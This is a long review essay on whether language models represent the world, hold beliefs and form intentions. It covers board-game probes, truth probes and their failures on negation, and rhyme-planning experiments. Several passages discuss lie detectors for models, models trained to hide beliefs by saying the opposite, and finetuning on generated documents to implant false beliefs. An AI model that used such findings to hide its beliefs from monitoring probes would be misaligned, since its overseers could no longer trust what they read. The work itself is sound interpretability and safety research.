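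Some arithmetic shows why the labels made such a difference. For a given tile, let $m$ be $+1$ if it belongs to the player about to move and $-1$ if it belongs to the opponent. Let $t$ be $+1$ if black is about to move and $-1$ if white is. The colour of the tile, with $+1$ for black and $-1$ for white, is then

$$c = m \times t.$$

A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of activations, so it cannot multiply $m$ by $t$ if the network has one direction for each. A non-linear probe can. The first probes had therefore found real information about colour, but they did some of the computation needed to turn it into "black" and "white".

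The new labels also suit the game, because whether a move is legal depends on which tiles are the player's own, and the rules are the same for both colours. Predicting legal moves requires information about whose tile is where, and a network that stores this instead of the colours can use the same computation on every turn.

The 2023 intervention could not have revealed this. On any single turn, changing a tile from black to white is the same as changing it from mine to theirs, so an edit that works under one description works under the other. Researchers can distinguish the two descriptions only by comparing turns. A push in the "mine" direction makes the network treat the tile as black when black is about to move, and as white when white is. Describing that direction as meaning "black" would therefore require an exception for every other move.

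A probe's failure is weak evidence that a network doesn't represent something, because the researchers may have chosen the wrong labels. Even if an activation passes the tests for information and use on one kind of case, it could still represent any of several things. Harding's framework makes the issue explicit, since it counts only probes that could plausibly stand in for the later layers. If those probes have to be linear, the label "mine" passes the test for information and "black" does much worse.

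The researchers chose the labels, but they couldn't choose which ones a linear probe would predict well, so it would be too quick to conclude that content depends on the researchers. Frances Egan has a subtler view about cognitive science in general. She thinks a computational theory explains a capacity by specifying the mathematical function that a mechanism computes. Saying that the mechanism represents edges, tiles or anything else in the world adds a gloss that connects the mathematics to the capacity we wanted to understand. The gloss is useful, but the mechanism would compute the same function in surroundings where another gloss suited it better.

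Goldstein and Levinstein describe a network that fits Egan's view well. Nanda and colleagues trained it on addition that wraps around, as hours do on a clock, and found that it places its inputs on a circle and adds them there. If we use it to work out that four hours after ten o'clock is two o'clock, we may say that its states represent hours. If we used it for the twelve months instead, the same states would represent months, without any change inside the network.

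The same could be true of Othello-GPT. Suppose gardeners in some village turn flowerpots over according to the rules of Othello and record their moves in the same notation. A network trained on their records would be exactly like Othello-GPT. Someone who explains content by causes or selection would say that this network represents flowerpots, while Egan would say that only the gloss has changed. But even on her view, "mine or theirs" is a better gloss than "black or white", because it describes a distinction that the computation makes on every turn, whether the players use tiles or flowerpots.

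### Whether language models represent the world

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that large language models have representations, using one condition from each of several theories. Probes show that the models' activations carry information, and interventions show that these activations affect the output. Fodor also required representations to interact in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning, and for this condition Goldstein and Levinstein cite work on world models. The last two conditions are that the states mirror the structure of what they represent and that something like selection produced them.

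Gurnee and Tegmark found evidence for structure in the activations of Llama-2, which had learned only from text. Linear probes could read the locations of places and the dates of events from those activations. In a more artificial setting, Shai and colleagues trained transformers on sequences from a process with hidden states. The activations formed a geometric pattern that matched the probabilities an ideal observer would assign to those states. The activations also held information about symbols beyond the next one.

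Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3 examples that matched names of reds to numerical colour values, and it could then match names of blues. Goldstein and Levinstein take this to show that GPT-3 has an underlying space of colours. But the experiment measured only GPT-3's answers, so it is indirect evidence about internal structure. Abdou and colleagues provide more direct evidence, because they compared the internal vectors for colour words with people's judgments of how similar the colours look. The overall case for representation draws on many different models, and no single model has passed all five tests for a single content.

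Yetman asks whether language models could do what they do without representations, by memorising text and looking up likely continuations. He argues that this explanation fails in some important cases, which leaves representations as the only plausible alternative. He claims that at least some of the models' behaviour depends on representations, so a sceptic can't refute him by finding other behaviour that depends on memory or shortcuts. He doesn't take a view on whether the models represent the world or only properties of text, or on whether they believe anything.

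The most serious objection to Goldstein and Levinstein is that a model's state may vary with where cities are without having the function of tracking them, because training rewarded the model for predicting words. Millière and Buckner accept that this training gives a model's states the function of tracking grammar, because verbs depend on subjects and both are in the text. But they say that predicting the next word is not, on the face of it, a suitable objective for giving a state the function of tracking a city. Mollo and Millière reply that later training can supply this function. When people prefer accurate answers, training favours the states that help produce them, and the accuracy of an answer about a city depends on the city itself.

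This reply works best for facts that people check during training. It is less clear that rewarding a few thousand accurate answers gives a function to a state that tracks the location of a village nobody asked about. Structural accounts have less of a problem here, since the village has its place on the same map. The map's origin in text doesn't help the sceptic much, because historians also know Carthage almost entirely through texts and remains, yet their thoughts are about Carthage.

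The evidence that language models represent grammatical properties is therefore strong on every account that allows networks to represent anything. The evidence that they represent places and dates is good if representation requires only that the network exploit a structural correspondence, but open to dispute if the state must also have been selected for that purpose.

### Thermostats and early vision

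In an old-fashioned thermostat, a strip made of two metals bends as the room cools and closes a switch, which turns on the heating. The bend carries information about the temperature, and the thermostat uses it. A lamp placed beside the strip will make it bend as though the room were warm, and the room will get cold. The strip even has a function, because its designers put it there to track the temperature.

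A warm rock also carries information about temperature, as *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) observes, but it does not have the function of doing so. The paper asks whether a thermometer represents the temperature by itself or only for someone who reads it. A thermostat needs no reader, since its switch responds to the strip even when nobody is there. It also meets Yetman's conditions fairly well. Its behaviour is robust in a simple way, because it keeps the room at a steady temperature through draughts, sunshine and changes in the weather.

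Anyone who accepts these conditions should therefore accept that the strip represents the temperature. But as with Price's thermometer, hardly anyone would say that the thermostat knows how warm the room is. Ramsey could reply that the strip is only another wire and doesn't represent anything. If he is right, the conditions are too weak, and it remains open whether a more demanding kind of representation would imply a mind.

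Early vision is a better test of that. Some cells in the first visual area of the cortex respond most strongly to edges at a particular angle. Later stages of vision use their signals to work out the shapes of objects, the animal's behaviour depends on the result, and evolution has shaped the whole process. The activity of these cells is therefore as strong a candidate for a representation as anything inside an animal. But when David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel discovered such cells in the 1950s, the cats they studied were under anaesthetic, so the cells responded to edges even though the cats presumably saw nothing.

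Even in an awake cat, the activity of one such cell isn't a belief that there is an edge, and the cat can't want or plan anything in virtue of it. Harding has states of this sort in mind when she calls her sense of the word "fairly thin" and says that it concerns parts of systems. A state can therefore represent something in this sense without being a cognitive state, if a cognitive state is one in virtue of which a system believes, knows, intends or is aware of something.

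Some psychologists will disagree because they call all of the brain's information processing cognitive, including early vision. In their usage, the cells' activity is cognitive because the cells belong to an animal, and an identical response in a camera would not be. Followers of Brentano, who hold that only minds represent, will object that the strip and perhaps the cells represent only figuratively. They can still accept the results about Othello-GPT, but they need another word for what the experiments found. "Tracks" might do, if it allows for tracking something wrongly.

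Yetman points out that most theories of human and animal cognition start from representations. On those theories, a system without representations could not believe that a subject is plural or that a tile is on e4. Finding representations in a network therefore removes one reason to doubt that it could have beliefs. It doesn't show that the network has beliefs, just as the activity of the cells in an anaesthetised cat doesn't show that the cat is looking at something.

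## What it takes for a representation to be a belief

A novelist can represent Paris as being in Germany without believing that it is. Belief requires something more, perhaps a mark that separates the sentences she takes to be true from those she is only considering. Since 2022, researchers have looked for such a mark in language models by training probes on their activations.

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) set out conditions that an internal representation should meet before anyone calls it belief-like. They look inside models because the usual ways of finding out what people believe don't carry over. An economist can learn whether someone thinks rain is more likely than snow by offering her a choice between a dollar if it rains and a dollar if it snows, but this doesn't work for a model, which can't collect the dollar and may not want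 it. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that many theories of belief don't require an internal representation. They want one for practical reasons, since researchers can read every activation in a model and, in 2024, had rather little behaviour to go on.

### Four requirements

The first requirement is accuracy, meaning that the sentences a model marks as true should mostly be true on subjects it should have learned about. Beliefs can help explain why a model answers so many questions correctly only if many of those beliefs are true. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that beliefs be reasonable, since a model trained on bad data might reasonably believe falsehoods. But reasonableness is harder to test than truth, and it doesn't explain success as well.

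Coherence includes consistency. A model that marks "Paris is in France" as true should mark "Paris is not in France" as false. It should also give "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" the same verdict. The marking must extend to logical combinations too, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Theories of rational belief have similar requirements. A simpler reason to require consistency is that if the verdict changed with the phrasing, nobody could say what the model believed.

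Uniformity means that one method of reading truth from a model's internals works across subjects, such as cities, numbers and job applicants. Researchers can train a probe only on sentences whose truth they know, but they want to use it on sentences whose truth they don't. Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic requirement. They say a model that tracked truth differently in each subject would still have beliefs in some sense, but no single representation of them. Representations that seem to differ between subjects might turn out to be uniform once researchers have a better theory of where to look.

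Finally, the model has to use the mark as a believer would. Suppose someone leaving the house in the rain asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers push the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity and the model recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that the model uses the mark in this way. This is harder to test than whether a network uses grammatical number, because the effects of a belief depend on the believer's goals, as with the skater on thin ice.

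Accuracy and use roughly match Harding's criteria of information and use, while coherence and uniformity have no counterpart there. All four requirements come in degrees. People are inconsistent too, and Herrmann and Levinstein think that the better a representation meets each requirement, the more helpful it is to call it belief-like. If nothing inside a model met them well, they would see little point in ascribing beliefs to the model. They leave open whether beliefs must also be stable over time.

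Uniformity seems the least important of the four criteria for deciding whether a model has beliefs. A person's belief about cities is still a belief even if it is found in a different part of her brain from her beliefs about numbers. A representation that the model never used would be a much weaker candidate for a belief than one that was stored differently for different subjects.

### Predicting truth from activations

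Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, collected 6,084 statements on six topics, about half of them true. They built most of these from tables. For example, they took "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" from a table of elements and made a false version by replacing 1 with 34, a number from another row. They trained a probe, a small neural network that read the activations at one layer, to output the probability that a statement was true. They always tested it on a topic left out of its training, so it couldn't succeed by learning facts about that topic.

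At the best layer, the probe was right 71 per cent of the time on average for Meta's OPT-6.7b and 83 per cent for Llama 2 7B. When OPT itself was given a few worked examples and asked which statements were true, it was right 54 per cent of the time, little better than chance.

The probe did worse on 245 statements that OPT had generated, with accuracy of 56 to 64 per cent depending on the layer. A stricter threshold for "true" raised the best figure to 71 per cent. A later replication, *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), closely matched these results. The weaker performance matters because a lie detector would have to work on a model's own statements. But OPT's false statements were presumably mistakes rather than lies, since nobody had given it a reason to deceive.

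Encoding how a particular text will treat a sentence helps a language model predict that text, but this only sometimes matches whether the sentence is true. Azaria and Mitchell argued that a model should have an internal marker of truth. In their example, a model that predicts text well should assign a high probability to "The sun orbits the Earth" being followed by a remark that this is an old misconception, and to do that it must encode that the sentence is false. But a medieval astronomer who wrote the same sentence would not have added that remark.

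The probe's scores are incoherent in one of their own examples. The probe gave "Kevin Durant is a basketball player" a score of 0.99 and "Kevin Durant is basketeer" 0.05, although they describe "basketeer" as a rare word for a basketball player.

### Searching for consistency without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, had already tried to do without labels. They hoped to find out what a model knows even where people can't check the answer. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), starts from a yes-no question such as "Are cats mammals?" and writes it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" ($x^+$) and once with "No" ($x^-$). From the activations for each version they subtract the average for all versions ending in the same word, so that the probe can't simply detect the final word. The probe then gives each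 version a probability of being true, $p(x^+)$ and $p(x^-)$, and training minimises the average over all questions of

$$\big(p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big)^2 + \min\big(p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\big)^2.$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is small when at least one of them is close to 0. If the probe outputs 0.9 for "Yes" and 0.1 for "No", the first term is zero and the loss is $0.1^2 = 0.01$. If it outputs 0.9 and 0.6, the loss is $0.5^2 + 0.6^2 = 0.61$. If it outputs 0.5 for both, the first term is zero, but the second is still $0.5^2 = 0.25$.

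The formula never mentions which answer is correct. Even so, CCS was right 71.2 per cent of the time across ten datasets and five models. Asking the models directly, and correcting for their bias towards one answer, gave 67.2 per cent, and a probe trained with labels gave 83.7. (Burns and colleagues tested a sixth model but left it out of these averages, because it had trained on nine of the datasets.)

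They also put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one to make the models more likely to answer wrongly. This had little effect on most models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the accuracy of CCS on its activations rose from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent. UnifiedQA's activations seem to have encoded the right answer even when its output was wrong, though this is evidence from a single model.

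A weakness of the formula is that swapping the two probabilities doesn't change the loss. An output of 0.1 for "Yes" and 0.9 for "No" also gives a loss of 0.01, so training can't distinguish a probe for truth from a probe for falsehood. Burns and colleagues scored whichever labelling of the answers did better on the test set, so the method could never do worse than 50 per cent.

Properties unrelated to truth can score well too. For the pair "Bats are blind" and "Bats are not blind", a probe for what people commonly say might output 0.9 and 0.1, which gives the same loss of 0.01 as the correct outputs, 0.1 and 0.9. This can happen in practice because, as *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains, subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two versions, but the next most prominent difference need not be the model's knowledge.

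### What happened when researchers added "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt both kinds of probe for LLaMA 30b in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. They noticed that Azaria and Mitchell's data contained hardly any negated sentences, so they wrote some, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

Probes in Azaria and Mitchell's style correctly classified 81 to 83 per cent of the original scientific facts, depending on the layer, but only 37 to 41 per cent of the negated facts. Guessing would give about 50 per cent, so the probes must often have classified a negated sentence as if the "not" were missing. Adding the original facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to 53 to 60 per cent.

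CCS did no better, with an accuracy between 50 and 57 per cent, although its loss was very low, between 0.003 and 0.013. At two of the three layers Levinstein and Herrmann report, the probe's average output was at least 0.97 for sentences without "not" and below 0.04 for sentences with it, so the probe had learned to detect negation. An output of 0.97 for one sentence and 0.03 for its negation gives a loss of less than 0.001, whichever of them is true. A low loss is therefore no sign that a probe has found truth. These results don't overturn the original accuracy figures, because Levinstein and Herrmann used short sentences and their negations instead of the longer yes-no texts that Burns and colleagues mostly used.

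Adding more logic wouldn't fix this. For any property, the probability that a sentence is true and has the property and the probability that it is false or lacks the property add up to 1. So "true and easy to verify online" is as coherent as "true".

Accuracy is not enough either. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a forecaster whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. The forecaster predicts prices very well by reversing everything his uncle says. His forecasts depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but they are not what the uncle believes. A probe might likewise turn a model's activations into accurate judgments that the model itself never makes.

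### One direction for truth, or two

In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark used short, unambiguous statements, such as ones about which country a city is in, along with negated versions. Their mass-mean probe averages the activations for true statements and those for false ones, then takes the difference between the two averages as the direction of truth.

They also asked a model whether a statement was true or false, changed its activations along the candidate direction, and checked whether the probabilities of the answers "True" and "False" changed to match. From experiments like these they concluded that sufficiently large models compute the truth of such statements and represent it linearly. This is the best early evidence that models use such a representation, but the task is narrow. A direction that controls whether a model answers "True" could represent only the answer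 the model is about to give and have no influence on anything else the model does.

Marks and Tegmark also found that the direction for statements about cities seemed to differ from the direction for their negations. One of their hypotheses was that models have several separate features for truth. Bürger and colleagues proposed a neater explanation in *Truth is Universal* (2024), according to which truth occupies a plane with at least two directions. In simplified form, a statement's truth adds to the activation

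$$\tau\, g + \tau p\, s,$$

where $\tau$ is $+1$ for a true statement and $-1$ for a false one, and $p$ is $+1$ for an affirmative statement and $-1$ for a negated one. The direction $g$ tracks truth in general, while the contribution along $s$ changes sign with negation.

This could explain the failures with "not", as an example with invented lengths shows. Let $g$ and $s$ be at right angles, with lengths 1 and 2. A probe trained only on affirmative statements will find the direction $g + s$. Along that direction, an affirmative statement scores $\tau(1 + 4) = 5\tau$, which has the right sign. A negated statement scores $\tau(1 - 4) = -3\tau$, so the probe classifies true negations as false and false ones as true. Training on both kinds of statement lets a probe find $g$. The poor results on negated statements are therefore compatible with a model that encodes whether those statements are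 true.

The product $\tau p$ can also be read as the truth value of the statement with any negation removed. For "Paris is not in France", $\tau$ and $p$ are both $-1$, so the product is $+1$, the truth value of "Paris is in France". The direction $s$ may therefore register only that "Paris" and "France" belong together.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports a result that fits this well. Probes trained on simple affirmative facts were almost perfect on new ones from layer 4 onwards, but on negated facts the same probes had an AUROC of about 0 in layers 4 to 10. (AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5 and always getting the order wrong gives 0.) The problem disappeared in the middle layers. Perhaps the early layers match the city with the country and later ones take account of the "not". If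 so, the probe at layer 4 isn't detecting truth, even though it classifies nearly every affirmative sentence correctly.

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) tested truth directions on negations, conjunctions, disjunctions and question answering, and found that not every model has a consistent truth direction. More capable models tended to have more consistent ones.

### Four things a truth probe might be reading

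Even a probe that copes with negation could be reading something other than what the model takes to be true. Its output might follow what people commonly say, what the current speaker would assert, or what the text so far treats as true. These readings agree about nearly every sentence in an ordinary dataset. Most people say that Paris is in France, most characters would assert it, and most texts assume it. To separate the readings, researchers need sentences about which they disagree, and have to present each one in a suitable setting:

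| Sentence | Setting | True? | Commonly said? | Would the speaker assert it? | Does the text treat it as true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Bats are blind." | A zoologist's lecture on how well bats see | No | Yes | No | No |
| "The Moon is a hologram." | A novel in which a conspiracy theorist is speaking and the narrator makes clear that he is wrong | No | No | Yes | No |
| "Paris is in Germany." | A novel in which Germany has annexed Paris and the speaker refuses to accept it | No | No | No | Yes |
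| "Goldfish can remember things for months." | A fairy tale in which goldfish forget everything within seconds, as the speaker has often seen | Yes | No | No | No |

Common opinion differs from the other three readings on the bats, the speaker differs on the Moon, and the text differs on the annexation. Every pair of readings therefore disagrees in at least two rows. For example, to tell whether a probe follows the speaker or the text, researchers would check its outputs for the Moon and Paris. The goldfish are included to detect a probe that outputs "false" for anything odd. A real experiment would need many sentences of each kind, and researchers should first check that the model gets them right when asked in a neutral conversation.

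von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, carried out something close to the Moon test. They had three models adopt personas whose views contradict reality, such as a conspiracy theorist, and reviewed 8,916 of the resulting answers by hand. Many of the eight probes they tried, all from earlier work, failed to flag the falsehoods reliably. The probes had particular trouble when the correct and incorrect answers both came from the same persona. That comparison is the fairest one, because a probe that merely notices the presence of a conspiracy theorist gets no credit. Von Klinski and colleagues want training data in which truth no longer goes together with the properties that usually accompany it.

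Conversations can have a similar effect. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 27B on general factual questions fell from 99.0 to 11.8 per cent after the model had been playing "opposite day". After a conversation about chakras, its accuracy was 95.0 per cent on the general questions but fell from 77.8 per cent to 0 on questions about chakras.

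These figures cover only the model's answers, but its activations changed too. A factuality direction could classify an answer as factual at the start of a conversation and as non-factual by the end. The direction may track what the text presents as true, or the model may have changed its mind. It might also have accepted the claim for the sake of the exchange without believing it. One could test this by following the chakra conversation with a request from someone else, such as a doctor preparing a leaflet, and checking whether the direction's classifications and the model's advice both return to what they were at the start.

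By contrast, when Burns and colleagues used misleading questions, in which the text treated wrong answers as right, CCS was unaffected. This suggests that CCS does not track what the text treats as right. Different probes may detect different things.

### Giving a model a false belief

A perfect detector of truth would be a poor detector of belief, because believers make mistakes. A better test is to give a model a false belief on purpose and see whether its activations and its behaviour both change. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, did this with 24 false claims, most of them in Llama 3.3 70B. At the plausible end were recent events that hadn't happened, and at the other was the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. They compared three methods:

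- **Prompting.** They had Claude write 20 persuasive system prompts for each claim and kept the best.
- **Mechanistic editing.** They changed the parts of the network associated with a fact, using a method called AlphaEdit.
- **Synthetic document finetuning.** They trained the model on 40,000 generated documents that took the claim for granted, such as news articles and textbook passages, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

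They measured what they call belief depth in three ways. The first was generality. A model taught that cakes bake at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F) had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining its equipment. Another model judged which temperature each response fitted better. Claims taught by prompting or finetuning carried over to such tasks, though the most absurd ones had less effect on practical tasks. Claims inserted by mechanistic editing mostly didn't carry over.

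Tests of robustness distinguished prompted models from finetuned ones. Slocum and colleagues told models that they had just been finetuned on something false and should reason from first principles, and had a second model argue against the claim for four turns. Prompted models often gave in, while finetuned models generally held on to all but the least plausible claims, and some tried to persuade their opponent. Letting a finetuned Qwen model think for up to 1,200 tokens made no consistent difference. The researchers suspect that this is partly because current training gives models little incentive to criticise what they already believe, so holding on to a claim may not be a sign of conviction.

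The third measure was a truth probe trained on general knowledge. A result counted as a success only if the probe classified the false claim as true and the correct one as false. It did so for most claims in both the prompted and the finetuned models, but the prompted models tended to drop the same claims when challenged. An ordinary truth probe can therefore fail to distinguish a claim that a model will defend from one that it will drop, which is a strong reason not to describe the probe's output as the model's beliefs.

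Slocum and colleagues therefore tried a harder test in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones, and added 20 subjects about which they had implanted nothing. For each of the 60, they trained a probe to separate true from false on the other 59 and tested it on the one left out. These probes identified most of the false claims, but they missed all the finetuned claims about events after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five about earlier events. The linear probes could not distinguish the model's representations of the claims they missed from its representations of things it had learned in the ordinary way.

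The claims that the probes did catch may still have been beliefs. Generated documents contain more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and a probe could detect a quirk like that. The researchers examined one of the probes and found that it relied partly on features for hypothetical scenarios and for how "normal" a text was.

The inverse cube law is the hardest case to classify as a belief or not. The finetuned model used the law to solve physics problems, but correctly identified it as false when asked to find the errors in a text that stated it. Because Herrmann and Levinstein's requirements come in degrees, researchers can report that the model's belief was fairly general but not very coherent.

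*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a compromise in which researchers train a model on documents that match facts listed in its prompt, so that it learns to rely on such lists. This works better than an ordinary prompt, but the resulting beliefs are still less robust than finetuned ones when someone challenges them over several turns.

Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested whether detectors can find a belief that a model hides. He used 13 models trained to say the opposite of what they believed. He identified the hidden beliefs from the reasoning the models wrote before answering, and checked that these beliefs carried over to other tasks. For comparison, he also tested 31 models that were only prompted to lie. Among those, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. On the 13 trained models, the two activation probes and a classifier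 based on output probabilities did much worse. Only a judge that read the written reasoning remained strong, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney had selected beliefs that showed up in that reasoning. He concludes that current lie detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what models believe. Someone with a demanding view of belief could reply that the reasoning didn't reveal real beliefs either, in which case there were no beliefs for the probes to detect.

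### Scoring the evidence

| Requirement | Score so far | Main reason for not scoring higher |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | High for short, settled facts | Lower for statements that a model writes itself |
| Coherence | Moderate, and better in middle layers and more capable models | Negation reverses some probes, and implanted claims can pass one test and fail another |
| Uniformity | Moderate across subjects, low across personas and conversations | The same sentence can get a different verdict in a new setting |
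| Use | Moderate for answering "true" or "false" | Few tests of whether truth directions affect other tasks |

These scores combine results from many models and probes. No study here shows a single representation in one model scoring well on all four requirements, and a set of representations that each met a different requirement wouldn't be a belief. The scores for coherence and uniformity may also be too high, because *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) argues that representations of truthfulness rely on superficial resemblance.

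However, a probe can score poorly because of flaws in the probe rather than in the model. Early probes failed on negated statements partly because their training data contained no negations. A probe can also fail when a model adopts a persona because its designers never trained the probe to separate the persona's views from the model's. So the evidence is stronger against the claim that existing probes read beliefs than against the claim that models have them. The case for calling the finetuned models believers is stronger than the case for calling any truth direction a belief, because those models relied on a false temperature in code and estimates and defended it in argument.

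Improving the score for use would be most valuable, and researchers already have most of what they need to do it. They could take the model that learned that cakes bake at 450°F, find a truth direction from sentences about cities and animals, and push the activation for "cakes bake at 450°F" towards falsity while the model writes code for the smart oven. If the temperature in the code drops to 350°F and the rest of the program stays the same, the direction plays part of the role of a belief in a task where nobody has asked what is true. If only the answer to "True or false?" changes, the direction represents a judgment that the model can report but doesn't act on.

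## Evidence for planning, intention and introspection

Even a truth direction that a model relied on in every task would show only what the model believes, not what it intends. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe explained the difference with a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The shopper's list is like an intention. If butter is on it and he buys margarine, he has made a mistake in the shop. The detective's list is like a belief, so if he writes down butter when the shopper bought margarine, the mistake is in the list.

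In a language model, predictions are hard to distinguish from plans because the model writes the same text that it predicts. If an activation represents the last word of a line before the model has written the line, the activation could be a prediction of how the line will end or a plan to end it that way.

### Writing towards a rhyme

Planning means settling on an outcome in advance and choosing steps because they lead to it. For example, a poet who plans a rhyme might choose "rabbit" before starting the line and pick words that make it a natural ending, while a poet who improvises writes whatever fits so far and looks for a rhyme only at the last word.

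In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used circuit tracing to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a couplet. After "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model writes "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, although they had expected it to improvise.

When they then suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model ended the line with "habit" much more often, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". They could also make it end the line with "green", which fits neither the rhyme nor the story, by adding a feature for that word. Adding "green" and suppressing the two rhymes changed the last word only if they did it at the line break.

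The earlier words changed too. The "rabbit" features contributed to the choice of "like", which sets up a comparison with an animal, and without them the comparison disappeared. This is the best evidence against improvisation, because if the model were improvising, its choice of last word couldn't affect the words before it.

In a random sample of 25 poems, adding features for "rabbit" or "green" made the model end its line with that word in 70 per cent of cases. This is the intervention's success rate and doesn't measure how often the model plans. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their tools may have missed some, or the model may not always plan.

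### Rhymes and articles in 23 models

Other researchers can't repeat these experiments on Claude, because its weights aren't public. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, used a simpler method on 23 publicly available models with 1 to 32 billion weights. They divide planning into two stages. In forward planning, a model forms a representation of a later word at an earlier position. In backward planning, it uses that representation to choose the words in between.

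They worked with ten families of rhymes, such as words ending in "-ight", and 105 first lines for each family. To push a model from one family to another, they averaged its activations at the end of the first line over 85 lines from each, and added the difference, slightly enlarged:

$$s_{1 \to 2} = 1.5\,\big(\bar{x}_2 - \bar{x}_1\big).$$

Here $\bar{x}_1$ and $\bar{x}_2$ are the average activations for the original family and the target family. The researchers added this vector at a single token and let the model write the second line normally. They did this for the remaining 20 lines in each family, sampling 50 continuations of each line.

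When steered, most models rhymed with the target family about as often as they had rhymed correctly without steering. The exceptions were among the models that were worst at rhyming. For example, Gemma2 9B followed a line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing" without steering, and with "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" when steered towards "-ight".

To test for backward planning, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second line, then had the model fill in the missing word. A model given only "And stood for years, enduring every" isn't shown "brick", the word the line is supposed to rhyme with. If it still writes "trick" more often than it would after lines written for other rhymes, the words before the gap must make that ending more likely. All the models showed this effect, and steered lines led to the new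 rhyme about as reliably as unsteered lines had led to the original one.

They found something similar when models answered questions. Steering a model from an answer such as "eye" to "heart" made it write "an" less often and "a" more often, even though the article comes before the noun. All 23 models showed this effect.

They also identified two attention heads in Gemma2 9B that carry the planned rhyme forward. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. Copying the steered activations of only these two heads into an unsteered run reproduced between 59 and 93 per cent of the steering effect in four couplets. This partly fills a gap in circuit tracing, which takes attention patterns as given. The same heads had little effect when the model answered questions, so this model has no single "planner" that handles every kind of plan.

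### Three ways to get from "starving" to "rabbit"

Some critics think that language models can't plan at all. Maar and colleagues quote the argument that a system which spends constant time on each word "cannot possibly be doing principled reasoning on its own", but reply that models might still plan in a simpler, heuristic way, as people do when they speak. That seems right, since a speaker doesn't have to search through thousands of possibilities to choose "an" before "elephant".

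Association is harder to rule out. "Golden" often occurs near "light", so a vector that promotes "light" might also promote "golden" without the model choosing "golden" as a way of reaching "light". The test with the missing last word can't distinguish planning from association, because words associated with an ending also make that ending more likely. Human poets rely on association too, but someone who is planning can usually do more. For example, a poet who wants to end with "rabbit" but isn't allowed to use comparisons will find another way to reach that word, perhaps by having the man chase a rabbit.

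Researchers could run the same test on a model by banning the usual lead-up words and checking whether it still reaches the same ending with unusual wording. They could also check whether suppressing the "rabbit" features at the line break stops this. If the model only produces the next most common phrase and misses the rhyme, association explains the results well enough.

The third possibility is that the activation at the line break is like the detective's list, a prediction that the line will probably end in "rabbit". A good predictor would use that prediction to work out which words come before, so it would have the same effects as a plan. To tell the two apart, researchers could replace "like" with a word that makes "rabbit" an unlikely ending. A mere predictor should then expect a different ending, whereas a planner should try to steer the line back to "rabbit". Many models have had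 further training that rewards good answers, which is some reason to think their representations are more than predictions. Maar and colleagues found that this training usually strengthened the signs of planning.

### What intending adds

Intending differs from wanting, since people intend to do things they don't want to do, such as exercise, and want things they don't intend to pursue. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) uses Cohen and Levesque's definition of intention as "choice with commitment" and lists the roles Bratman gave to intentions. An agent with an intention has to work out how to carry it out, rules out conflicting intentions, and keeps track of whether the attempt is working.

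For example, someone who intends to take the 9 o'clock train to Leeds has to work out how to reach the station, can't also agree to a 9 o'clock meeting in York, and will look for another train if this one is cancelled. Someone who merely hopes to be in Leeds doesn't have to do any of this.

Iwan Williams looked for such marks inside language models in *Intention-like representations in language models?* He considered two candidates, output features and function vectors. Output features directly raise or lower the scores of particular words, and they include the features that Lindsey and colleagues found. Function vectors represent a task. If a prompt gives a few examples such as "hot, cold" and "big, small", certain attention heads help the model continue with opposites. Researchers average each head's output over many examples and add the averages. The resulting vector can make the model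 perform the task.

Friedman and Duede report his verdict on each of the five marks:

| Mark of intention | What it requires | Williams's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Directive function | The state is there to make the world match its content. | Plausibly met in some models |
| Distant ends | It can concern something well in the future. | Met over at least ten tokens, and perhaps longer spans are possible |
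| Abstract ends | More than one outcome could satisfy it. | Met |
| Commitment | It is stable, fits with other intentions and ends deliberation. | Doubtful |
| Planning | It works together with other plans. | Met only in part |

The conclusion about abstract ends fits the later results on rhyme. A model steered towards "-ight" can finish with "light" or "night", much as someone can intend to buy a birthday present without having decided which. An intention to finish a sentence in a certain way is still an intention, even if it covers only ten tokens, a very short span by human standards.

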